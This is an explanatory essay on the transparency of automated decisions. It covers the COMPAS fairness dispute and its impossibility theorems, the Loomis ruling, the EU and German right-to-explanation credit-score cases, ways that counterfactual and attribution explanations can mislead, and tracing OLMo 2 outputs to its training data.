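| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend, then compared the score's error rates by race. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a medium or high score, a *false positive rate* of 44.8%. The rate for white defendants was about half that, at 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates were still unequal, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. COMPAS therefore fails *error-rate balance*,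 which requires both error rates to be equal across groups.

Northpointe compared how often Black and white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with such scores, 1,369 reoffended, or 63%. Of the 854 white defendants, 505 did, or 59%. This share is the *positive predictive value*, and a score that has the same value in each group satisfies *predictive parity*. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, defended COMPAS by a similar standard, *calibration*, under which people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. The small difference between 63% and 59% did not weaken Northpointe's case, because if anything a medium or high score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

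There is a good reason for each standard. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. And a defendant who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a greater chance of a high-risk score than a similar defendant of another race.

### Why the two tests conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the result in Broward County was not a coincidence. Her argument needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

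- p is the *base rate*, the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the proportion of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the proportion of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the proportion of the others whom the score flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

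FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must also differ.

In this example, a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Since these make up 60% of all flags, the score must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the score flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not, or 17.1%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and reoffenders are equally likely to be missed, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

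In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The identity doesn't depend on how COMPAS works, so it would apply equally to a published formula or a judge's guesses.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities and not yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

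1. Within each group, a fraction v of the people who receive the score v do reoffend (calibration).
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No method of scoring can meet all three, with two exceptions: the groups have equal base rates, or the data allow perfect prediction.

The two groups of 1,000 show why. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. By the second and third conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, which gives

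500x + 500y = 500 and 700x + 300y = 300.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0. If both groups had 500 reoffenders, the two equations would be identical and many solutions would exist. Giving everybody a score of 0.5 would then meet all three conditions, though a judge would learn nothing about any individual from it.

Requiring only rough equality does not avoid the problem, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. COMPAS classified about 65% of the people in ProPublica's table correctly, which is far from perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up.

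### Choosing what to give up

One way to choose between the two tests is to ask what happens to the people the score flags. If they are punished more harshly, people who will not reoffend receive more undeserved punishment, on average, in the group with the higher false positive rate. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the longest and shortest penalties. If those penalties are twelve months and none, people who will not reoffend serve an average of 4.8 months in the first group of the example and about 2.1 in the second.

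A high-risk flag can also lead to help. US federal courts use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which is meant to direct efforts to reduce a person's risk after conviction. Its false positives may give people support they did not need, and its false negatives may deny support to people who did need it.

It also matters how serious each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that weigh a missed reoffender between 2.6 and more than 15 times as heavily as a wrongly flagged person. Such ratios favour a low cutoff, which catches more reoffenders but also flags more people who would not reoffend. The ratios are judgements about how much a harmless person's liberty is worth, so they shift the dispute to a more useful question but don't settle it. Knowing which decision the score will inform doesn't always determine the right criterion either. When a judge is deciding on release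 before trial, the judge needs a score that means the same for everybody, while a defendant who would not reoffend needs protection from needless detention.

Another reply is that the theorems only rule out meeting all the conditions at once, so an authority can relax one. If it kept the PPV at 0.6 in both example groups and lowered the first group's false positive rate from 40% to 17.1%, the score would miss about 371 of that group's 500 reoffenders, up from 200. Chouldechova finds the same problem in the real data. If Black defendants had the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants, their false negative rate would rise from 28% to around 70%.

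She thinks it is better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between groups. If the score wrongly flagged 20% of harmless people and missed 40% of reoffenders in both example groups, 75% of flagged people would reoffend in the first group and 56% in the second. Smaller departures from predictive parity also allow a wide range of error rates. One way to adjust the error rates is to set a different cutoff for each group, but then two people with the same score can receive different labels because of their race. Such a compromise reduces the conflict, but somebody still has to justify it to the people it disadvantages.

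A more basic problem is that courts care about new crimes, but the data only record arrests. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova quotes, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. Suppose 500 people in the second example group committed new crimes and police arrested only 300 of them. The true base rates would be equal, and the apparent difference would come from policing. ProPublica's test and Northpointe's would both miss this because they use arrests as the measure of reoffending. Comparing scores with arrests cannot show whether arrest is the right outcome to predict, which is a question for validation.

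### Whether reading the formula would have helped

ProPublica could not see how COMPAS calculated its scores. According to *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included education and employment but called the specific calculations proprietary. Experiments with simpler rules give reason to doubt that these undisclosed calculations caused the unequal errors.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, trained a linear model on the Broward data with only two inputs, age and number of past convictions. It performed about as well as COMPAS. *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, in Chicago Policy Review, reports that a version with seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, and that the two-input model showed almost the same bias as COMPAS. A simple formula can therefore produce much the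 same pattern of errors as COMPAS's secret one.

Dressel and Farid also asked people with little or no expertise in criminal justice to make the predictions, and found that COMPAS was no more accurate than these participants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020) repeated this experiment and got a similar result, with an accuracy of 64% for the participants and 65% for COMPAS. However, algorithms did better than people in the other datasets they examined.

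In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to the comparison. The company wrote that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the 137 questions serve a separate assessment of a person's needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-input model on the data they used to build it, which can exaggerate accuracy. It viewed equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS worked. The correction about inputs is fair, but outsiders could easily make that mistake because they could not read the formula.

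Secrecy caused a longer dispute over age. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation that multiplies age by a fixed number, so each extra year should lower the raw score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this on people with no known criminal record before the current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation were right, a graph of the lowest scores against age would be a straight line. Instead, each year lowers the general raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 up to age 50 and 0.021 after that.

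Northpointe replied that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" for practitioners. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues answered that an equation is not an informal description, and that Northpointe seemed to concede the point about age in its reply.

Rudin and colleagues also used the finding to criticize ProPublica's analysis. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica had run a regression, a statistical model that separates the influence of several factors. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues object that the regression assumed that the effect of age was linear. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for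 white defendants, so a badly modelled age effect could look like an effect of race.

The objection only partly applies to ProPublica's regression. The published results show that it sorted people into three age bands, with cutoffs at 25 and 45, rather than fitting a straight line. These bands are crude because they treat a 26-year-old like a 44-year-old, so the regression may not fully adjust for age. The objection applies more directly to a regression in Chouldechova's appendix, which does enter age as a straight line. In that regression, the odds of a false positive were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after similar adjustments.

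Rudin and colleagues had to estimate the effect of age, which anyone with the formula could have checked in minutes. After subtracting this estimate from the scores, they also found that knowing a person's race barely improved predictions of the remainder. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. But their data lacked the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS have the ground truth.

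Seeing the formula would not have settled whether COMPAS is fair. The best evidence for this comes from Rudin and colleagues, who tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Anyone can read this rule and see that the difference in ages between the two groups causes the imbalance, but people can still disagree about whether a court may treat youth as a reason for detention when this burdens one race more. Rudin and colleagues rightly argue that this disagreement is at least easier to have about a rule that both sides can see.

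### Loomis and the secret formula

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge may use a score whose calculation the defendant cannot examine. Prosecutors believed that the defendant, Eric Loomis, had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

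Loomis argued that due process gave him a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of the calculation because it was secret. The court rejected the appeal. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could correct any mistakes in its list of 21 questions and answers, and could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

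The ruling does limit the score's use. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Reports that contain a score must carry written cautions:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program combines its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
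- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The cautions tell a judge to be careful but not how careful. None requires the report to give a false positive rate, either overall or for any group, although a county can calculate one from scores and arrest records without seeing the formula. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who cannot see the formula, and so does not know how much age or past offences contributed to a score, cannot sensibly adjust it for something COMPAS ignores, such as a new drug treatment programme.

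Even the parties to the case could not establish how COMPAS treats men and women. Loomis contended that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS scored both sexes alike and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Bradley did not determine which account was correct, but accepted the use of gender because it made the score more accurate. ProPublica's figures suggest that this concern about accuracy was reasonable. In Broward County, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

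Checking the answers on a form is also a weaker safeguard than the court supposed. Rudin and colleagues describe how a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, whose COMPAS form contained an error. He found the error but could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret.

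## The Austrian credit-score ruling: what an explanation owes the person affected

Someone in the European Union who is turned down because of a credit score has a right to the kind of answer that Glenn Rodríguez could not get about his COMPAS form. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a computer alone may make a decision that seriously affects a person only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

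Lawyers long disputed whether this phrase gives people a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does, describing "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The court said much less about how anyone could tell whether an explanation is true.

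### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the law by giving CK neither meaningful information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. D&B had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

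After the decision became final, the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered that D&B had done enough, although the company had added no information since the judgment. CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which asked an expert what D&B should hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the explanation.

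There was good reason to check the explanation, because the information D&B had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. If D&B had described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her the contract, its explanation was unfaithful. The Vienna court thought the right to information would be useless if companies could give incorrect information, and asked the CJEU what the law requires.

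### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The judges based this wording partly on a comparison of GDPR translations, since the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is adequate. A company is not excused from this duty because its system is complex.

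The English text of the judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The addition matters because CK would learn almost nothing about why she was refused from a list of data alone.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The CJEU told the Vienna court that if D&B had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see that profile. D&B would also have to explain how it produced that profile and why it differed from the one it had sent her.

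The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify it. The CJEU replied that another part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data, but the court did not give them a matching right to check the explanation. CK can make sure that D&B has her correct date of birth, but she has no comparable way to test D&B's account of how it used that date.

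A court or regulator may be able to test this for her. Under the ruling, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A judge who receives a formula still has to establish that the company used it in her case.

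### Changing the input until the decision flips

The CJEU suggested that a national court could find an explanation sufficient if it tells the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This resembles the *counterfactual explanation*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The usual version looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision.

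With the parameters (1, −2, 0), the lender's program refuses the applicant with income 4 and debt 3, because twice the debt is more than the income. If incomes and debts come in whole units, several changes would have led to an approval:

| Income | Debt | Result | Decision | Change from the real application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Refused | None |
| 4 | 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Approved | Debt down by 2 |
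| 7 | 3 | 7 − 6 = 1 | Approved | Income up by 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Approved | Income up by 1, debt down by 1 |

"You would have got the loan if your debt had been 1" and "You would have got the loan if your income had been 7" are both true of the model. An applicant will think the problem is too much debt if they hear the first, or too little income if they hear the second.

Choosing the smallest change doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone has to decide how to compare a unit of income with a unit of debt, and that comparison isn't part of the lending rule. If the two count equally, the debt explanation is better, because it requires a change of 2 units rather than 3. But suppose that incomes in the lender's records typically vary by 3 units and debts by only 1. Then the income change equals the typical variation in income, while the debt change is twice the typical variation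 in debt, so the income explanation is better.

A counterfactual also reveals very little of the rule. A different lender might approve anyone whose debt is below 2, whatever their income. That lender could truthfully give this applicant the same sentence about debt, even though a raise would not change its decision.

For a model with too many inputs to try by hand, a program can search for the change. It starts from the applicant's data and repeatedly adjusts the inputs to bring the output closer to an approval, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. This is much like training, except that the program adjusts the inputs instead of the model's parameters. Without restrictions, the search may produce a change the applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger. Developers can restrict it to things people can change, which makes the advice more useful but can conceal that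 age counted against the applicant.

### Methods that disagree

Other explanation methods, called *feature attribution*, give each input a number for its contribution to the output. These methods can conflict even for the lender's three-parameter model. One multiplies each input by its parameter, so income contributes 4 and debt contributes −6, which makes debt the reason for the refusal. Another compares the applicant with the average applicant. If the average income is 7 and the average debt is 3, the applicant's income lowers the result by 3 and the debt makes no difference, so income is the whole reason. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and the phrase "meaningful information" does not specify which one the lender must report.

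Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such conflicts at work, and compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and even about whether an input had raised or lowered the output. When the researchers asked practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations, many relied on personal preference, such as favoring the method they knew best.

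Some attribution methods can also mislead a person who wants to know what would have happened with different data. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that several widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in one input would raise the output. They recommend choosing the question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This favours the CJEU's suggestion of a counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it on the altered input.

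But a company can influence which counterfactuals a search finds. These searches move step by step from the applicant's data and stop at the first good answer they reach, so a slightly different starting point can lead to a very different answer. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They trained models on loan and crime data so that an auditor would find that two groups needed changes of about equal size to get a better decision. When they slightly altered the data of people in the favoured group before the search began, it found changes up to 20 times smaller for that group. This was a laboratory demonstration, not evidence that any credit bureau does the same. A bureau that wanted to hide a reason could do so more easily by choosing which counterfactuals to report. If either a lower debt or a different postcode would have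 reversed a refusal, it could mention only the debt.

### A description is not a justification

Even if D&B gave CK a complete and faithful explanation, it might describe a bad rule. Selbst and Barocas (2018) make this objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. People ask for explanations partly because they expect to recognise whether the reasons are sensible. But machine learning often finds statistical relationships that match no reason people would think of, so a person can know what the rule is without knowing whether it is a good one. Kroll's credit model that relies on clothing has the same problem. To judge such a rule, Selbst and Barocas want to know why its developers built it as they did, so they propose that companies document those choices.

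In *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), Loi, Ferrario and Viganò also ask for information about the design. They say a company should publish its system's goal, how it turned that goal into something a computer can optimise, and evidence of how well the result serves the goal. For a credit score, this would include what counts as a default and how often people with each score default. Counterfactuals about CK cannot supply these facts, because the facts concern everyone the bureau scores. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), three researchers in Germany have shown mathematically that the most popular explanation methods cannot tell a person whether the decision was wrong. This is to be expected of methods that examine only the model and its input, since neither shows whether the person later repaid.

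Wachter and colleagues reply that a person can contest a decision without understanding the whole model. Suppose the applicant with income 4 has already repaid most of the recorded debt and now owes only 1. The sentence "You would have got the loan if your debt had been 1" then shows that the mistake in the records decided the case. Rodríguez lacked this information. A single counterfactual can occasionally discredit the rule as well. An applicant who learns that a man with the same record would have been approved has grounds for a discrimination complaint, even if the other inputs remain unknown.

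The reply works well for errors in the data and for obviously improper grounds, but badly when the data are right and the person objects that, for example, moving house often is weak evidence of whether someone pays their bills. The CJEU wrote that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, and a person might want to contest it on either basis. To argue that the rule relies on weak evidence, they need information about its accuracy that they have no means of collecting.

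### How courts have applied the ruling

Two months later, the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, turned the CJEU's suggestion into a legal requirement. The claimant had asked several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them had refused. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the judges ordered a credit bureau to list the data behind each score it had sent to those banks and to state what the score would have been without each item. They thought this would help her avoid behaviour that lowers her score, whereas the formula would be useless to her and valuable to the bureau's competitors. They also awarded her €3,000 for feeling powerless, although she would probably have fared no better if the bureau had followed the law.

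Because the order covers every item, the bureau can't pick out a harmless one. The court also anticipated that removing items one at a time can hide their effect. If a rule lowers the score of anyone with at least one unpaid bill, and a person has two, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. The bureau must therefore group similar items that have no effect alone and report the score without the whole group.

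A harder problem is that the order does not specify how to calculate a result "without" an item. For the lender's applicant, leaving out the debt could mean setting it to 0, which gives a result of 4 and an approval, or setting it to the average of 3, which leaves the result at −2 and the refusal in place.

Most of the later disputes have been about who may demand an explanation. In 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company's choice to deal with the person depends heavily on it. But a refused customer will find it hard to prove what a bank relied on. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set aside a judgment in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up. The lower court had assumed that a possible effect was enough and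 had not established that the company made any particular decision about him. The law professor Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts had mostly carried on as before the European rulings.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had given companies about him, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter.

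The court agreed with its Austrian counterpart that a person is owed an explanation only if a score contributed decisively to a real disadvantage, but it made this much easier to prove. The person has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA must produce evidence that it was not.

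If SCHUFA fails to do so, it must explain how it arrives at the rating for each type of data, how it weighs the types against one another, and why scores differ widely where they do. This is more than a counterfactual would reveal. SCHUFA also can't refuse by claiming trade secrecy in general terms. It nevertheless won its appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). That court must now examine the effect of each score, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

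One request was for information on what a score is worth as evidence. Pfitzer reports that the Federal Court of Justice found no right to this information in the GDPR, because the right of access doesn't cover whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. The Bayreuth judges had similarly dismissed the request, remarking that a probability is a probability. So a refused borrower in Germany can find out how SCHUFA weighed their credit history, but can't use the right of access to learn whether credit history, weighed that way, predicts default. The courts have in effect adopted Selbst and Barocas's distinction and given individuals a right only to the description.

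The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can now look inside the calculation only after it has harmed them. The objection is reasonable, because a person with a poor score would want to repair it before a landlord sees it. Supervisory authorities do not have to wait for a refusal, because the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work. They are also better placed than a single borrower to compare thousands of scores with what happened afterwards.

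German law has also begun to regulate the rule itself. A new provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a position paper by Germany's data protection authorities, interprets it as a further exception to the ban on automated decisions that lists criteria for scores. When companies rely on their legitimate interests to justify scoring, the authorities want them to consider the reasoning behind these lists even if a human makes the final decision.

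## OLMo 2: searching all 3.2 billion training documents

The Austrian and German courts dealt with how a finished scoring model treated one person's data. The data a model learned from is a separate thing to inspect, and the makers of most large language models keep it secret. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, published all the data used to train its OLMo 2 models, so they are a good test of how much people can learn about a model's behaviour from full disclosure of its training data.

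OLMo 2's training data is too large for a person to search by reading. The largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on 3.164 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A person who spent one minute on each document and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 26,000 years. Even a minute is a short time to read the average document, which has about 1,460 tokens, or around 1,000 words.

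Almost all of these documents come from *pre-training*, the first stage, in which the model learns from ordinary text. Ai2 then trained the model on another 81 million documents in a shorter middle stage. Only 1.7 million come from *post-training*, which teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

### Finding a phrase among trillions of tokens

Searching the training documents can replace some of the reading. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a response an OLMo model has just written and highlights the passages that also occur word for word in the model's training data. The user can click a highlighted passage to see the documents that contain it.

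The tool's speed comes from an index that Ai2 prepares in advance. A *suffix* is the text from some position to the end, so a text has as many suffixes as it has tokens. The index lists the suffixes of the whole training data in sorted order, like the entries in a dictionary. Suppose the training data consisted only of the sentence "the tower was built for the fair" and each word were one token. The index would have seven entries:

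1. built for the fair
2. fair
3. for the fair
4. the fair
5. the tower was built for the fair
6. tower was built for the fair
7. was built for the fair

The model now writes "the tower was painted for the king". To find the longest match that starts at the first word, the tool looks up the entire sentence. The index doesn't contain it, but alphabetically it would fall between entries 5 and 6. Entry 5 starts with the same three words and entry 6 starts with a different word, so the longest match is "the tower was".

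One lookup is enough because texts that begin alike are next to each other in a sorted list. An entry that shares its first four words with the model's sentence is closer to where the sentence would go in the list than any entry that shares only three, so the best match is always one of the two entries on either side of that position. A simpler program would search for "the", then "the tower", then "the tower was", and continue until a search failed.

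OLMoTrace does this from every position in the response at the same time. From the second word it finds "tower was", which it discards because "the tower was" already contains it. From the fifth word it finds "for the". The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Match.** The tool finds the longest match from each position and drops any that lies inside another. A match may not run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
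2. **Filter.** It keeps the matches that are long and rare. For each match, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data. Three tokens that each make up a hundredth of the data give one in a million, and three that each make up a ten-thousandth give one in a trillion. The tool keeps the matches with the smallest products, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response.
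3. **Retrieve.** A second lookup finds where each remaining match occurs. The tool fetches up to ten documents per match, choosing them at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping matches into one highlight and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It orders the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words and gives rare words more credit. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's response.

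Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take most of the computing, on 98 conversations from Ai2's own use of the models. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and each trace took 4.46 seconds on average. Reading the disks is the slowest part. Ai2 split the index into 12 pieces, and a lookup in each piece halves the remaining entries about 40 times, with two disk reads each time, so every token of the response requires about 960 reads.

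They also checked whether the documents were relevant. A human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0, for a different topic, to 3, for a direct match. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The team then used the language model GPT-4o as the judge to improve the settings, after finding that its ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.73. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 1.73 to 1.82 for the first document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five. With the final settings, it still rated more than a third of the first-ranked documents 0 or 1, meaning they were on another topic, too general or too uninformative. These ratings measure whether a document is about the same subject as the response, not whether the model learned anything from it.

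### What a match establishes

When an OLMo model wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and displayed ten documents containing them. For most pre-training documents, the user can also find the address of the original web page. To check the claim, the user can then judge the source, which may be unreliable or use the words in a misleading context.

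Because the index covers all the training data, a search can show either that an exact phrase occurs in the data or that it never does. A novelist could check whether the data contains a sentence from their book, and a researcher could check whether it contained a test's questions before the model was tested on them. Neither would have to trust Ai2's description of the data, although the search would miss text that had been translated or had a word changed.

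But the match does not show that the documents made the model write the sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence for it. They chose exact matches because they expect that documents sharing wording with an output probably influenced it, which they call a heuristic.

The heuristic can fail in several ways. The model might have learned the date from other pages that word it differently, and it might have written the same sentence even if none of the ten documents had existed. A document can also help without stating the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that traced facts to training examples and found that influential examples often supported an answer by teaching general associations between names and relations. Some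 data changes a model in ways that nobody could guess from reading it, as the number sequences in the next section do.

In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, and one line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled the line, or it may have learned a method that would produce the right line for numbers it had never seen. The match would be the same in either case, so we can learn little from a match about how a model produced its output.

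### The causal criterion

*Training-data attribution* means estimating how much each training document contributed to an output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) state the criterion that most researchers accept, which is how the output changes when the model is retrained without the document. For the Space Needle, this would mean deleting one of the ten documents, retraining OLMo 2 from scratch, and comparing the sentence's probability under the old and new models.

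Doing this for every document would take 3.2 billion training runs. Even at one hour per run, far less than a model of this size needs, doing them one after another would take about 360,000 years. Removing documents one at a time would also miss many causes. If ten pages contain the same sentence, deleting any one of them may change nothing, as with the two unpaid bills in the credit-score example. Such documents would have to be removed together, and nobody knows in advance which ones to group.

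*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. In the form that Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, use, the influence of a training document z on an output t is

influence(z, t) = −(H⁻¹ ∇L(t, θ)) · ∇L(z, θ)

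- θ is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- L(t, θ) is the *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the tokens of t. L(z, θ) is the same for z.
- ∇L is the *gradient*, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- H is the *Hessian*, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. It records how the gradient of the average training loss changes when each parameter moves.
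- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. It takes into account that after a small change to the data, training would settle at slightly different parameters.
- The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

The result estimates how fast the loss on t would change if z counted for slightly more in training. A negative number means z made the output more likely. Dividing the result by N and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the effect of removing z from the N training documents.

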